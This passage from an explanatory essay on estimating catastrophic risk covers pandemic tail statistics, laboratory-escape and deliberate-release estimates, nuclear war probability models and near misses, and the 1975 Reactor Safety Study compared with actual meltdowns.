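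The simulations may overstate the risk of the more frequent disasters. In them, the annual chance of a respiratory pandemic that kills the equivalent of 10 million people is 4.2%, which implies about five since 1900. There have been two, in 1918 and 2020, and the chance of two or fewer would be about 10% if the 4.2% figure were right. This is mild evidence against the figure, and Madhav and colleagues could reply that the risk has risen. One of their headline numbers also does not match their results. They say a pandemic as deadly as COVID-19, for which they cite 6.5 million reported deaths, has an annual chance of 2–3%. In their table of results, that is the chance of a pandemic that kills roughly 22 to 35 million people, while one that kills 8 million has a chance of 4.5%. Outsiders cannot check the model for the cause because Madhav and colleagues treat most of the code as commercial property.

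It is uncertain whether the risk is rising. Researchers at Ginkgo Bioworks, the biotech company behind the simulations, looked at historical trends for four groups of animal-borne viruses, including Ebola and the first SARS virus. They projected that these viruses could kill 12 times as many people in 2050 as in 2020, according to Medical Xpress' *Study* (2023). Such trends partly reflect better detection, and all four groups together have killed few people compared with influenza. Marani and colleagues calculate that if new diseases emerged three times as often, a pandemic like that of 1918 would occur about every 127 years, but they count fewer epidemics now than a century ago.

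### Why the average misleads

The 72 epidemics on Cirillo and Taleb's list killed an average of 4.9 million people each, but the median death toll was 76,000. Three of them (the Black Death, the Plague of Justinian and the 1918 influenza) account for nearly three quarters of the deaths. Removing the Black Death alone lowers the average to about 3 million.

Statisticians often describe a heavy tail with a power law, the kind of rule that asteroid sizes roughly follow. The chance that an event exceeds size x is proportional to

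x^(−a)

The smaller a is, the more slowly events become rarer as their size increases. If a is 1, events ten times as large are a tenth as common. If a is below 1, they are more common than that, so each tenfold increase in size adds more to the expected death toll than the last. The total then grows without limit, which makes the theoretical average infinite.

Cirillo and Taleb estimate a at about 0.62. No epidemic can kill more people than exist, so the true average must be finite, and they build in that limit with a mathematical transformation. This raises the average from 4.9 million deaths to 7 million. They also ran two separate tests 10,000 times each, one randomly changing every death toll by up to 20% and the other dropping up to seven epidemics from the list. In both tests, a stayed below 1. They conclude from this that governments should prepare for the worst cases rather than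 rely on the average result of an epidemiological model.

Corral (2020), in *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"*, fitted the same 72 epidemics with a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the death toll follows a bell curve. This distribution also has a heavy tail, but its average is finite. When he ran Cirillo and Taleb's tests on 72 epidemics simulated from it, the results looked just like those from the real data. A power law describes the 21 largest epidemics well enough, but the log-normal fits significantly better once smaller ones are included.

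This matters much more for the chance of a pandemic larger than any in the record than it does for the average. Corral finds that even under his log-normal, the sample average converges so slowly that 72 epidemics are too few to estimate the true average reliably.

### From 50 million deaths to a billion

Under a power law, an epidemic that has killed 50 million people has a probability of 20^(−a) of going on to kill a billion, because a billion is 20 times 50 million. The table gives that probability for three round values of a and for the fitted curves.

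| Assumed tail | Chance of passing 1 billion deaths |
|---|---|
| Power law, a = 0.34 (Corral's fit above 33,000 deaths) | 36% |
| Power law, a = 0.5 | 22% |
| Power law, a = 0.62 (Cirillo and Taleb) | 16% |
| Log-normal (Corral) | 10% |
| Power law, a = 1 | 5% |
| Power law, a = 1.5 | 1.1% |

The data do little to choose between these. Cirillo and Taleb's standard error allows a to be anywhere from about 0.4 to 1.7, which gives a chance between 32% and 0.7%. The estimate also depends on where the tail is taken to begin. Corral found that a keeps rising as he raises the cut-off and leaves out more of the smaller epidemics, as it should if the true distribution is log-normal. (Marani and colleagues' curve has an exponent of 0.71, but that applies to deaths per head per year and cannot go into this calculation.)

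Only three epidemics on the list killed more than 50 million people, and none killed a billion. Scaling the death tolls to today's population raises that count from three to nine, and two of the nine, the Black Death and the Plague of Justinian, pass a billion. Two out of nine is 22%, but with so few cases the true share could easily be from 3% to 60%. The two that pass a billion were both plague, which is now treatable.

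A mechanism ought to help here, since the biology of a virus limits how far it can spread and how many people it can kill. In simulations by Madhav and colleagues, probability falls much faster with size among the very largest pandemics. A 1,000-year pandemic kills 220 million people, only about three times the 68 million killed by a 100-year one. A power law would need an a of about 2 to match that, and would then put the chance that a pandemic reaching 50 million deaths goes on to reach a billion at about 0.3%. But Madhav and colleagues warn that their estimates for the largest pandemics depend on guesses about behaviour. People might respond to an enormous pandemic with drastic measures that stop it, or society might collapse and many more would die.

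In a conference abstract, Marani and colleagues estimate that a pandemic that kills most of the world's population should now occur at least once every 12,000 years, even if a vaccine or treatment takes only a year to develop. Cirillo and Taleb's list, which covers 2,450 years, includes no such pandemic, but at that rate the chance that it would include one is under 20%. The estimate is extrapolated from a curve fitted to much smaller epidemics, and it provides no evidence that a pathogen could kill that many people.

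### Laboratory escapes

None of these estimates includes pandemics that start in a laboratory. Madhav and colleagues leave them out, and the epidemics before 1945 predate modern virology. The nearest thing to a precedent is an influenza virus that spread in 1977. It probably came from a laboratory, according to the blog virology.ws, but it could as easily have spread through a clinical trial as through an accident.

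The question became urgent in 2012, when two groups reported that they had adapted a bird flu virus to spread between mammals. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* recounts that influenza researchers agreed to pause such work that January and resumed it a year later. In 2014 the US government stopped new funding for similar experiments while it assessed the risk. The two conflicting estimates that Beard and colleagues describe date from this period, and each multiplies the chance of a laboratory infection by the chance that it spreads.

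*Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (Lipsitch and Inglesby, 2014) estimates the chance that a laboratory doing this research will start a pandemic. American accident reports show four infections in about 2,044 laboratory-years at biosafety level 3, the second-highest level of containment, or 0.2% per laboratory per year. Models of influenza outbreaks put the chance that an infection would spread at 5% to 60%. Multiplying the two gives a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of a pandemic per laboratory per year. Ten such laboratories would add 0.1% to 1% a year to a natural rate of about one influenza pandemic every 30 years.

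They then estimated a death toll of 2 million to 1.4 billion, assuming that the virus infects 24% to 38% of the world's population and kills 1% to 60% of those infected. The low figure looks like an error, because their inputs give about 17 million, which also fits their estimate of at least 2,000 expected deaths per laboratory-year. The range is wide mostly because of the fatality rate, which nobody can know for a virus that does not exist yet.

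Ron Fouchier, who led one of the two groups, responded with an estimate for his own laboratory in Rotterdam in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* (2015). He noted that none of the four American infections involved a virus, so he started from fewer than one infection per 70,000 person-years. He divided that by 10 for sealed cabinets and trained staff, a factor he says he assumed, then reduced it by 65% for vaccination and by a further 80% for antiviral drugs. He divided the chance of onward spread by 100 because treated people should shed less virus, by another 100 because exposed staff go into quarantine, and by 2 because the virus was adapted to ferrets. For a laboratory with ten staff, he arrived at less than one escape with onward spread every 33 billion years.

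| Estimate per laboratory-year | Lipsitch and Inglesby | Fouchier | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of an infection | 0.2% | Below 1 in a million | 2,000 |
| Chance that it spreads | 5–60% | 0.00025–0.003% | 20,000 |
| Both, at the upper end | About 0.1% | 1 in 33 billion | About 40 million |

The chance of onward spread therefore accounts for more of the gap than the chance of infection does, and nearly all of its share comes from two factors of 100. Fouchier multiplies them as if they were independent, but several of his safeguards fail together if nobody notices an exposure, because the worker then gets no drugs and does not go into quarantine. If one exposure in ten went unnoticed, quarantine would reduce spread by a factor of about 9 on average, not 100.

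Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015), in *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"*, also disputed Fouchier's estimate of the chance of infection. Even when no infections have occurred in some number of laboratory-years, the true rate could be as high as 3 divided by that number. For 2,044 laboratory-years that is 0.15%, only slightly lower than the 0.2% they started with. They cited accidental infections at high-containment laboratories in China, Singapore, the United Kingdom, Russia and Taiwan, as well as widespread underreporting. They also preferred to measure risk per hour worked, because many people with access to a laboratory spend little time there. One American institute had three infections in 634,500 hours, or about 1% per full-time worker per year. That is around 100,000 times Fouchier's figure, so by this measure the chance of infection is the larger source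 of disagreement.

Fouchier is right that an average over ordinary laboratories is a poor guide to the risk at a better-equipped one. His safeguards surely lower the risk, but no experience could support a figure as long as 33 billion years. Someone who is 99% sure that he is right, and gives the other 1% to Lipsitch and Inglesby's lowest estimate, would expect one pandemic per million laboratory-years, about 33,000 times his rate. Lipsitch and Inglesby's range is easier to defend because it stays closer to recorded accidents, though they concede that it may be too high for laboratories like his. Both sides had already taken a position on whether the research should go ahead, and Fouchier's group was doing it. *The American Academy of Microbiology discusses gain-of-function research of concern*, an editorial, says that scientists never resolved the controversy and that COVID-19 revived it.

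### Deliberate release

Estimates of the risk of a deliberate pandemic have even less evidence behind them. People have carried out biological attacks, such as the anthrax letters posted in the United States in 2001, but anthrax does not spread from person to person in the way influenza does. Counting such attacks gives a rough rate of attempts to cause harm, but almost no information about the chance of a pandemic. Lipsitch and Inglesby wanted a risk assessment to cover theft from laboratories and misuse of published methods, but they did not quantify either risk. Madhav and colleagues left out deliberate release because they would have had to model the abilities and strategies of terrorist groups.

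Estimating the risk of a deliberate pandemic would require multiplying the number of people who want to cause one, the share of them who can make or obtain a suitable pathogen, and the chance that it spreads. Biology helps with the last, but the first two depend on people who hide their intentions and react to defences. Forecasters' probabilities for engineered pandemics are judgements based on little data. Some proposed threats, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules), have no precedent.

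AI could raise the risk by giving more people the necessary skills. The historical record can't show whether it does, because the people in it had no such help. Experiments can compare how well novices do laboratory tasks with and without an AI system, which would help estimate the second factor but not the first. Even then, a gain on a single task would not show how many people could complete every step.

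## Near misses and causal models: nuclear war

Governments have measured the blast, heat and radiation of nuclear weapons in many test explosions. The United States dropped nuclear bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945, and no state has attacked another with one since. Those two bombings offer only limited information about the likelihood and consequences of a modern nuclear war, according to the US National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023). Some estimates of the risk start from the number of years without a nuclear war, while others start from the steps that could lead to one.

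### Eighty-one years without a nuclear war

Suppose each year since August 1945 is a trial with the same chance of nuclear war. There have been 81 trials and no wars. That does not make the risk zero, because even at 1% a year there would be a 44% chance of 81 quiet years. The method that bounded natural extinction risk gives an upper limit here too, the annual risk p that would have left only a 5% chance of such a record:

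(1 − p)^81 = 0.05

The upper limit on the risk of nuclear war is about 3.6% a year. This limit is weak, since a risk that high would make nuclear war almost certain within a century.

For a best estimate rather than a limit, the usual tool is a rule from the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. It begins with a prior that treats every annual risk from 0 to 100% as equally likely. After s events in n trials, the chance of an event in the next trial is then

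(s + 1) / (n + 2)

With no wars in 81 years, this is 1/83, or about 1.2%. The chance of at least one war in the next m years is

m / (n + m + 1)

This gives about 19% for the 19 years to 2045 and 55% for the next 100 years. The 55% is lower than the 70% that a constant annual risk of 1/83 would give, because the estimated annual risk falls with each further year without a nuclear war.

These figures depend heavily on the prior. Laplace's rule would have put the chance of nuclear war in the first year at 50%, and 81 years of data have not fully offset that high starting estimate. The table compares Laplace's prior with three others. The Jeffreys prior, a common choice among statisticians who want to assume little, gives extra weight to risks near 0 and near 100%. The last two favour low risks and differ in the average risk they assume before any data.

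| Prior | Next year | To 2045 | Next century |
|---|---|---|---|
| All risks equally likely (Laplace) | 1.2% | 19% | 55% |
| Jeffreys | 0.6% | 10% | 33% |
| Low risks favoured, average 1% a year | 0.55% | 9.5% | 36% |
| Low risks favoured, average 0.1% a year | 0.09% | 1.7% | 8.5% |

Someone who started at 0.1% has learned almost nothing from eight decades of peace, because that is what they expected to see. (Experts and superforecasters, at 5% and 1% for a nuclear catastrophe by 2045, are nearer to the bottom of the table than to the top.)

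The start date matters less, but a later one raises the estimate. Martin Hellman dates the era of nuclear deterrence from 1955, which leaves 71 years without a nuclear war and raises Laplace's figure to 1.4% a year. An analyst who counts only the years since the Soviet Union collapsed has 35 of them and gets 2.7%. She may have dropped the Cold War because she thinks it was more dangerous than the present, but leaving it out more than doubles her estimate, because she has less data to pull the prior down.

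If the record starts a few months earlier, it includes Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The rule then gives 2.4%, with 1945 counted as a year of nuclear war. Baum, de Neufville and Barrett (2018), in *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War*, advise against relying on that case. The weapons were invented during the war, and only one country had them, so it could use them without fear of nuclear retaliation.

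The least plausible assumption is that every year carries the same risk. Hellman's 2021 chapter, *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, suggests that the worst month of the 1962 Cuban missile crisis probably held more than 10% of all the risk since 1955. If so, the risk that month was about 80 times the average, and counting crises may make more sense than counting years. The world has been through one crisis that severe without a nuclear war, so Laplace's rule gives the next one a 1 in 3 chance of ending in nuclear war. With one such crisis in 81 years, the estimated risk is 0.4% a year, a third of the figure from counting years. This estimate leaves out any risk from quieter times.

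### Hellman's chain of escalation

In 2008 Hellman estimated the risk by breaking one route to war into steps, some of which have happened. Hellman (2012), in *Nuclear Weapons, Risk and Hope*, lists four: an event that could start a crisis over Cuba, the crisis itself, the first use of a nuclear weapon, and escalation to full-scale war. The annual rate of war by this route is the rate of initiating events, λ, multiplied by the chance of each later step given the one before:

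λ × P₁ × P₂ × P₃

*Chance of nuclear war is greater than you think* (2009) reports that Hellman found three initiating events in about 50 years, a rate of 6% a year. The United States deployed missiles in Turkey from 1961, threatened a new naval blockade of Cuba in the 1980s, and later planned a missile defence system in eastern Europe. One of the three led to a major crisis, so the probability that an initiating event leads to one (P₁) is 33%. The last two steps have no historical frequency, and Hellman gave each a range of 10% to 50%.

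Multiplying the low ends of the input ranges gives a risk of about 0.02% a year, and multiplying the high ends gives about 0.5%, or between 2% and 39% over a century. Hellman calls this range a lower bound because it covers only one way for deterrence to fail, but that is true only if the inputs are right.

Together, the first two inputs give only the rate of crises, which is one in 50 years. Hellman counted three initiating events in that time, one of which became a crisis. If he had found six, with still only one crisis, the rate of initiating events (λ) would have doubled and the probability that one becomes a crisis (P₁) would have halved, leaving the result unchanged. He has since merged the two inputs into a single rate of major crises. But the standard 95% interval for one crisis in 50 years runs from one every nine years to one every 2,000, and the published range does not include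 that uncertainty.

The weakest estimate in a causal model of nuclear war is the chance that a crisis leads to war, because almost all the evidence for it comes from the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and the participants disagreed. President Kennedy put the odds of war between 1 in 3 and even. His national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, put the risk of a nuclear exchange at 1 in 100, and another adviser, Douglas Dillon, recalled no real risk at all. With one such crisis every 66 years, Bundy's figure gives an annual risk of 0.015%, and Kennedy's gives 0.5% to 0.8% if he meant nuclear war. One reason to distrust the lowest estimates is that none of the three men knew the Soviet Union had battlefield nuclear weapons in Cuba to repel an invasion, which came to light only in 1992.

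In his 2021 chapter, Hellman argues that the risk of nuclear war is on the order of 1% a year, because he finds both 10% and 0.1% implausible. At 10% a year, the chance of going 66 years without a nuclear war would have been about 0.1%. A risk of 0.1% a year would mean about a thousand years without one, but he expects 15 crises like the 1962 Cuban missile crisis in that time and thinks at least one would probably end in war.

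The argument against an annual risk of 10% is sound, but the argument against 0.1% depends on how dangerous one thinks the 1962 crisis was. If each crisis has a 1 in 10 chance of ending in nuclear war, the chance of at least one war in 15 crises is 79%. At Bundy's 1 in 100, the chance is only 14%, and 0.1% a year is, if anything, too high. Even if the annual risk does lie between 0.1% and 10%, it could be 0.2% or 5% as well as 1%.

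Hellman raised his estimate of the risk of nuclear war after Russia invaded Ukraine. *Sixty Years After the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Hellman, 2022) compares the earlier risk to playing Russian roulette once every 15 years, and the risk during the war to playing once a year. With a six-chamber revolver, the risk rises from about 1% to 17% a year. Even at the higher rate, there would be a 69% chance of no nuclear war in two years, so a short period without one is weak evidence about whether he was right.

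### A fault tree for false alarms

A war could also begin by mistake, if one side took a false alarm for a real attack and launched what it believed was a counter-attack. *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) uses a fault tree to model this kind of war between the United States and Russia.

The tree follows the American procedure for handling warnings. When one sensor system picks up a possible missile launch, operators hold a Missile Display Conference to investigate. If a second type of sensor seems to confirm the launch, they call a Threat Assessment Conference. If they are confident that the attack is real, they call a Missile Attack Conference and brief the president, who decides whether to launch before the incoming missiles land. The president might have up to half an hour to decide if the missiles were fired from another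 continent, but almost no time if they were fired from a nearby submarine.

In the base case, a false alarm can start a war in calm times or during a crisis. War is more likely during a crisis because leaders are readier to believe a warning, and an alarm from a single sensor may be enough if nobody can explain it in time. Barrett and colleagues took the chance of a crisis from Hellman, with a most likely value of 2% a year and a maximum of 6%, and assumed that each crisis would last 13 to 30 days. They took the number of false alarms from American records for 1977 to 1983 and assumed that Russia's procedures were similar. Because most of the inputs are uncertain, they ran the calculation 10,000 times, drawing values for those inputs at random from ranges.

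| Annual risk of war by false alarm | Median | Average | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible in calm times and in crises | 0.9% | 2% | 0.02–7% |
| Possible only in crises | 0.3% | 1% | 0.001–5% |

Two of the steps had no recorded failures. No American alarm is known to have reached a Missile Attack Conference, and no leader has launched in response to an alarm. Barrett and colleagues used the same uniform prior as Laplace for both steps. They knew of only one case in which a leader had considered a nuclear response to a warning, in 1995, when Russian radar operators mistook a Norwegian research rocket for a missile. With one case and no launch, Laplace's rule gives a 1 in 3 chance that a leader would launch next time. This is the weakest part of the model, and Barrett and colleagues say the method's shortcomings may be most obvious here.

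A simplified version for one country in calm times shows how much of the result comes from the prior. The records average 0.86 Threat Assessment Conferences a year, or about 32 over the 37 years the paper covers. None went further, so Laplace's rule gives a 1 in 34 chance that the next one will. Multiplying 0.86 by 1/34 and then by 1/3 gives a risk of about 0.8% a year. With half as many false alarms, there would be only 16 harmless ones to learn from, so the chance that the next one goes further would rise to 1 in 18 and the annual risk would still be about 0.8%. The alarm count, the best data in the model, therefore has almost no effect on the result. Barrett and colleagues found that the same effect partly offsets the benefit of reducing false alarms in their full model.

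They note that their median is close to Hellman's figure of about 1% a year for all causes. This supports their estimate less than it seems to, because their model uses his crisis rate and covers only one of the causes he meant to include. They also note that their average is below 8%, the upper limit implied by 37 years without a war, but almost any estimate people might propose would be below that limit.

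The model may be more useful for comparing policies. If both countries credibly kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, leaders would have more time to identify a false alarm, and the median risk would fall from 0.9% to 0.3%. Taking both forces off high alert half the time would reduce it to 0.5%. These comparisons depend less on the guess about how likely leaders are to launch, because setting that probability too high affects the figures before and after a change in much the same way.

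### Fourteen scenarios and sixty incidents

Baum and colleagues set out to cover every important route to nuclear war. They begin with two branches, one in which a state chooses to strike first and one in which it strikes because it wrongly believes that it is already under nuclear attack. For each branch, they multiply how often the dangerous situation arises by the chance that it leads to a launch, then add the two results to get the total rate.

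The first branch has six scenarios, because a direct war, a proxy war or a crisis can each escalate on purpose or against the wishes of both sides. The second branch has eight. Four begin with a nuclear explosion that is not an act of war, such as an accident or a terrorist bomb, and four begin with false alarms. The false alarms can come from a military exercise, a harmless event such as a research rocket, a human error or a technical fault. In 1979, for example, a technician at the North American air defence command loaded a training tape of a simulated attack into a live computer.

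They then listed 60 historical incidents, including the Second World War, and matched them to the scenarios. They did not calculate a probability because they thought any figure would involve too much guesswork. It would require judging how close each incident came to nuclear war, and historians disagree about that.

The list also probably includes a larger share of American incidents than of other countries' incidents, because the United States is relatively open and well studied. Some incidents, such as the Cuban crisis, fit several scenarios, so adding the scenarios together could count the same danger twice. The scheme is still helpful for checking what narrower estimates cover. Hellman's 2008 calculation covers part of the crisis scenarios, and the false-alarm model leaves out every deliberate first strike.

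### Luck or safeguards

Baum and colleagues cite two opposing views of the historical incidents. Lewis and colleagues argued in 2014 that many of them came quite close to nuclear war, which would mean the world has been lucky. Tertrais argued in 2017 that none has come close since 1945. If he is right, the incidents show that safeguards and cautious leaders have worked.

Much of the disagreement is about what happened. During the Cuban missile crisis, American destroyers dropped practice depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface, unaware that it carried a nuclear torpedo. In one account, the submarine's captain, Valentin Savitsky, ordered the torpedo readied, and another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, talked him out of it. In another, Arkhipov helped calm him, but the submarine was never close to firing.

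Even people who accept the first account can disagree about what it means. Scouras (2021), in *On Assessing the Risk of Nuclear War*, notes that Soviet procedure required the consent of three senior officers. Some readers will conclude that the rule worked, others that catastrophe was avoided because Arkhipov happened to be aboard. Hellman suggests a chance of around 25% that the crew would have used the torpedo, reasoning that one of two officers wanted to. But the views of two men on one submarine are a poor guide to what other crews would have done.

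Near misses are better evidence when the remaining steps to catastrophe can be studied elsewhere. Hellman's example is Concorde, the supersonic airliner, which had no fatal accidents until July 2000, when one crashed after a burst tyre ruptured a fuel tank and started a fire. Concorde's tyres had been failing at least ten times as often as those of ordinary airliners, and more than 10% of the failures had pierced a fuel tank. An analyst could have estimated the chance of a fire from the record of other aircraft. No comparable record exists for the last step to nuclear war. Hellman suggests using war games that ended in nuclear war, but their players know that nobody will die.

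The incidents do put a limit on how lucky the world can have been. Of the 60 on the list, 59 ended without nuclear war. If each had carried an independent 5% chance of war, the chance of getting through all 59 would have been about 5%. Ten incidents at 25% each would have been about as hard to survive. So the record allows a few very close calls, or many remote ones, but it counts against the idea that dozens of incidents were each close to a coin toss. (Anyone who accepts the observer-selection argument will give this less weight.)

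Data on how many false alarms reached each stage of review could narrow the disagreement most directly. From 1977 to 1983, American operators held 999 Missile Display Conferences and six Threat Assessment Conferences, so the first check stopped more than 99% of alarms. That supports the safeguards view for the early stages, but it is little evidence of what a president would do. The US military stopped releasing these figures in the mid-1980s. Newer figures would show whether the checks still work as well, and Russian figures would show whether the American record is typical.

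It would also help to know whether the safeguards in each incident were independent. In January 2018, officials in Hawaii mistakenly announced a North Korean missile attack. The National Academies give three reasons why the US government did not overreact: other sensors showed no attack, the officers who made the mistake reported it at once, and nobody in Washington thought North Korea was likely to attack Hawaii. They then consider the same error in North Korea, where radars have less backup, an officer might be afraid to admit a mistake, and leaders might well have expected an American attack after President Trump's recent statements. If a crisis can weaken every safeguard at once, a long run of harmless alarms in calm times is poor evidence of what would happen in one.

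More archives would help too. The political scientist Andrew Bennett says that the known close calls are a biased and incomplete sample because so much remains secret, and that a fuller list could help to set a lower limit on the risk. Each newly discovered incident would show that dangerous situations arise more often than people thought, but because it ended without war, it would also lower the estimated chance that any single incident escalates. The most informative discoveries would show how an incident stopped. Repeated cases of officers breaking the rules to prevent a launch would suggest that luck prevented war, while repeated cases of officers following them would suggest that safeguards did.

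### What the National Academies concluded

The National Academies study grew out of a proposal by Hellman, who had called in 2008 for scientific bodies to estimate how often deterrence would fail. The committee reviewed methods for estimating this but did not produce an estimate. It found little direct evidence for calculating the probability of nuclear war, and found it unclear whether the overall risk is rising or falling. Given these large uncertainties, it also questioned how useful an overall figure would be to policymakers.

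Nuclear risk is hard to model partly because adversaries adapt. Unlike an asteroid, a government may respond to a new defence by building more missiles or planning to strike earlier. A measure that lowers the risk in a model can therefore raise it in practice. For example, the proposal to lower alert levels part of the time works only if neither side can tell when the other is off alert. A side that could tell might be tempted to attack during those periods.

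The committee also warned that every analysis rests on assumptions about what adversaries want, what they can do and which scenarios to include. It asked analysts to state these assumptions and show how they affect the results. For some parts of the problem, the only information is the judgement of experts, who have their own biases. Careful methods for questioning experts can help, but they cannot make up for the lack of past cases.

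It was more positive about narrower questions, such as how reliable a warhead is or which of two policies reduces risk more. A decision-maker can use the policy comparison even if the absolute risk estimates for both policies are wrong. The follow-up, *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism: Phase II* (2024), examined the methods US agencies use. For nuclear war, they rely heavily on intelligence assessments, war games and analyses of how adversaries weigh their decisions. The report recommends that analysts model how events depend on one another and how risks change over time. Simple models of nuclear war usually leave out both by multiplying a few constant probabilities.

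### From nuclear war to existential catastrophe

These estimates are all for the chance of a nuclear war, and some include wars in which only one weapon is used. A large exchange between the United States and Russia would be a global catastrophe through blast, fire and radiation alone. Whether it could become existential depends largely on a separate mechanism, nuclear winter. Soot from burning cities would rise high into the atmosphere and block sunlight, causing harvests to fail around the world.

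The first analyses of nuclear winter appeared in the 1980s, and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev said they influenced his work on arms reduction. The effect is still disputed. It depends on how many cities burn, how much soot they produce, how high it rises and how long it stays there, and on how well people store, share and grow food. The National Academies list climatic effects, unlike immediate deaths and injuries, among those that are not yet well known or are difficult to quantify.

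An estimate of existential risk must therefore include at least two more uncertain factors. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 30% chance of nuclear war this century and that a third of such wars become large exchanges. If 1 in 10 large exchanges led to a collapse from which humanity never recovered, the existential risk would be 1%. If only 1 in 1,000 did, it would be 0.01%. Two people who agree on the chance of war could still differ by a factor of 100 on the existential risk.

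Hellman cites studies in which a war between India and Pakistan, which together have about 300 nuclear weapons, kills up to a billion people by disrupting the climate. That would be one of the worst disasters in history but not, by itself, an existential catastrophe, since about seven billion people would survive.

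## Calculations from theory and how they have fared

The fault tree for nuclear war by false alarm can't be checked against an actual case, because no such war has happened. Estimates for nuclear reactors and the Space Shuttle were also made in advance, but accidents followed, so those estimates can be compared with what happened.

### The Reactor Safety Study

The first estimate of accident odds for American power reactors came from a 1957 poll of experts by the US Atomic Energy Commission. The Commission asked them about an accident in which a reactor suddenly loses its cooling water and both the emergency cooling and the containment building fail. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, the Commission put the chance at around 1 in a million per reactor-year and admitted that nobody would ever know the exact figure.

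The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), also known as WASH-1400, used a calculation instead of a poll. Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, led a team of about 60 people for three years. They wanted to estimate the chance of a core melt, in which the fuel overheats and melts, because only a core melt could release large amounts of radioactivity. American reactors of the type they studied had run for about 200 reactor-years without one, so the team had no observed frequency to use.

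The analysts began with event trees, which start from one failure, such as a burst cooling pipe, and branch at each safety system that should respond, depending on whether that system works. Some paths end with a safe reactor and others with a melted core. To find the chance that a safety system fails, the analysts used fault trees to trace the failure back to faulty pumps and valves, operator errors and maintenance errors. Pumps and valves fail often enough to have known failure rates, even if the whole system has never failed.

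Suppose, with invented numbers, that a cooling pipe bursts once in 1,000 reactor-years, that either of two emergency pumps can cool the core, and that each pump fails 1 time in 100. If the pumps fail independently, both fail 1 time in 10,000, and the core melts this way once in 10 million reactor-years. But if 1 in 20 pump failures has a cause that disables both pumps, such as a flood or a maintenance error repeated on each, both fail about 1 time in 1,700. This makes a meltdown about six times as likely, even though each pump is still as reliable.

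Adding up all the paths gave about one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years, or a 1 in 200 chance each year for the 100 reactors the country expected to have by 1980. The most likely core melt would kill nobody. Rasmussen's team calculated a 1 in a million chance each year that an accident at any of the 100 reactors would kill 1,000 people or more, and noted that this was also the chance of a meteor killing that many people in an American city. They said their probabilities were uncertain by a factor of five either way.

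The study's comparison with a meteor strike got more attention than its estimate for a core melt. In *Nuclear Reactors*, an episode of the television programme The MacNeil/Lehrer Report, Jim Lehrer summed up the main finding as being that a serious accident was about as likely as a meteor hitting a city, which left little or nothing to worry about. The study's estimate of the chance of a core melt somewhere in the country was 5,000 times higher.

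### What the Lewis committee found

Critics attacked the calculations, and in 1977 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission appointed a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis. Its members included earlier critics and defenders of the study. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) endorsed event trees and fault trees as a method but could not tell whether the core-melt figure was too high or too low. They were sure only that its error bounds were "greatly understated".

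Some of the study's choices had raised its estimate of the risk, such as not accounting for people improvising in an emergency, as the staff of the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama did during a fire in 1975. Others had lowered it, such as an inadequate treatment of failures with a common cause. Lewis and his colleagues could not weigh these effects against each other. They were also unconvinced that fires, earthquakes and accidents started by people added as little to the risk as Rasmussen's team had concluded.

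The list of accidents might also have been incomplete. Rasmussen's team had argued that their systematic search was unlikely to have missed anything important. Lewis and colleagues replied that no event tree can be complete in a mathematical sense, so analysts have to show that the accidents they left out add little to the risk. They also found the report "inscrutable", which had made it hard for outsiders to check. One member of the group, Frank von Hippel, doubted that the method could ever give high confidence that the chance of a core melt was well below the upper limit implied by experience.

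The Commission accepted the criticism and disavowed the executive summary. Two months later, in March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. According to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's history *The Reactor Safety Study*, the accident restored the study's reputation because Rasmussen's team had named small leaks of coolant and operator error as major contributors to the risk, and both played a part in the accident. Identifying an important route to an accident does not, however, establish that the team's estimate of the overall frequency was right.

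### Counting meltdowns

The world's power reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, about 5,000 of them in the United States. At the rate calculated in 1975, about one core melt would be expected in that time. Three accidents have destroyed reactor cores at large power stations: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima Daiichi in 2011, where three reactors melted. The observed rate depends on what one counts, for example the three accidents or the five reactors.

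| What counts | Events | Reactor-years (rounded) | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States only | 1 | 5,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
| World, by accident | 3 | 20,000 | 1 in 6,700 |
| World, by reactor | 5 | 20,000 | 1 in 4,000 |
| Light-water reactors, by accident | 2 | 15,000 | 1 in 7,500 |

The last row leaves out Chernobyl, which had a Soviet design. Rasmussen's team studied only American reactors, so the first row is the fairest test of their 1975 figure. It is also the weakest test, because even if the figure were right, there would be a 22% chance of at least one melt in 5,000 reactor-years.

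At the 1975 rate, the probability of three accidents worldwide would be about 8%, and that of five independent melts only 0.4%. But the three melts at Fukushima were not independent, because one earthquake and the tsunami that followed it disabled the cooling of all three reactors. Treating all five melts as independent would repeat the study's mistake about common causes, though counting Fukushima as a single accident hides the risk that a site with several reactors can lose several at once.

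Every rate in the table is higher than the study's estimate of 1 in 20,000 but within the original factor of five, though the count by reactor is right at the limit. The study probably underestimated the rate by a factor of about three. Its estimate could still be right, because 1 in 20,000 falls within the standard 95% interval for three accidents in 20,000 reactor-years, which runs from 1 in 32,000 to 1 in 2,300.

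One defence of the study has fared worse. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, which drew on reviews by the electricity industry's research institute, concluded that the 1975 figure could be too low by a factor of less than four, and was probably about 12 times too high. The first claim still stands. If the figure really were 12 times too high, the chance of three or more accidents by now would have been about 1 in 11,000.

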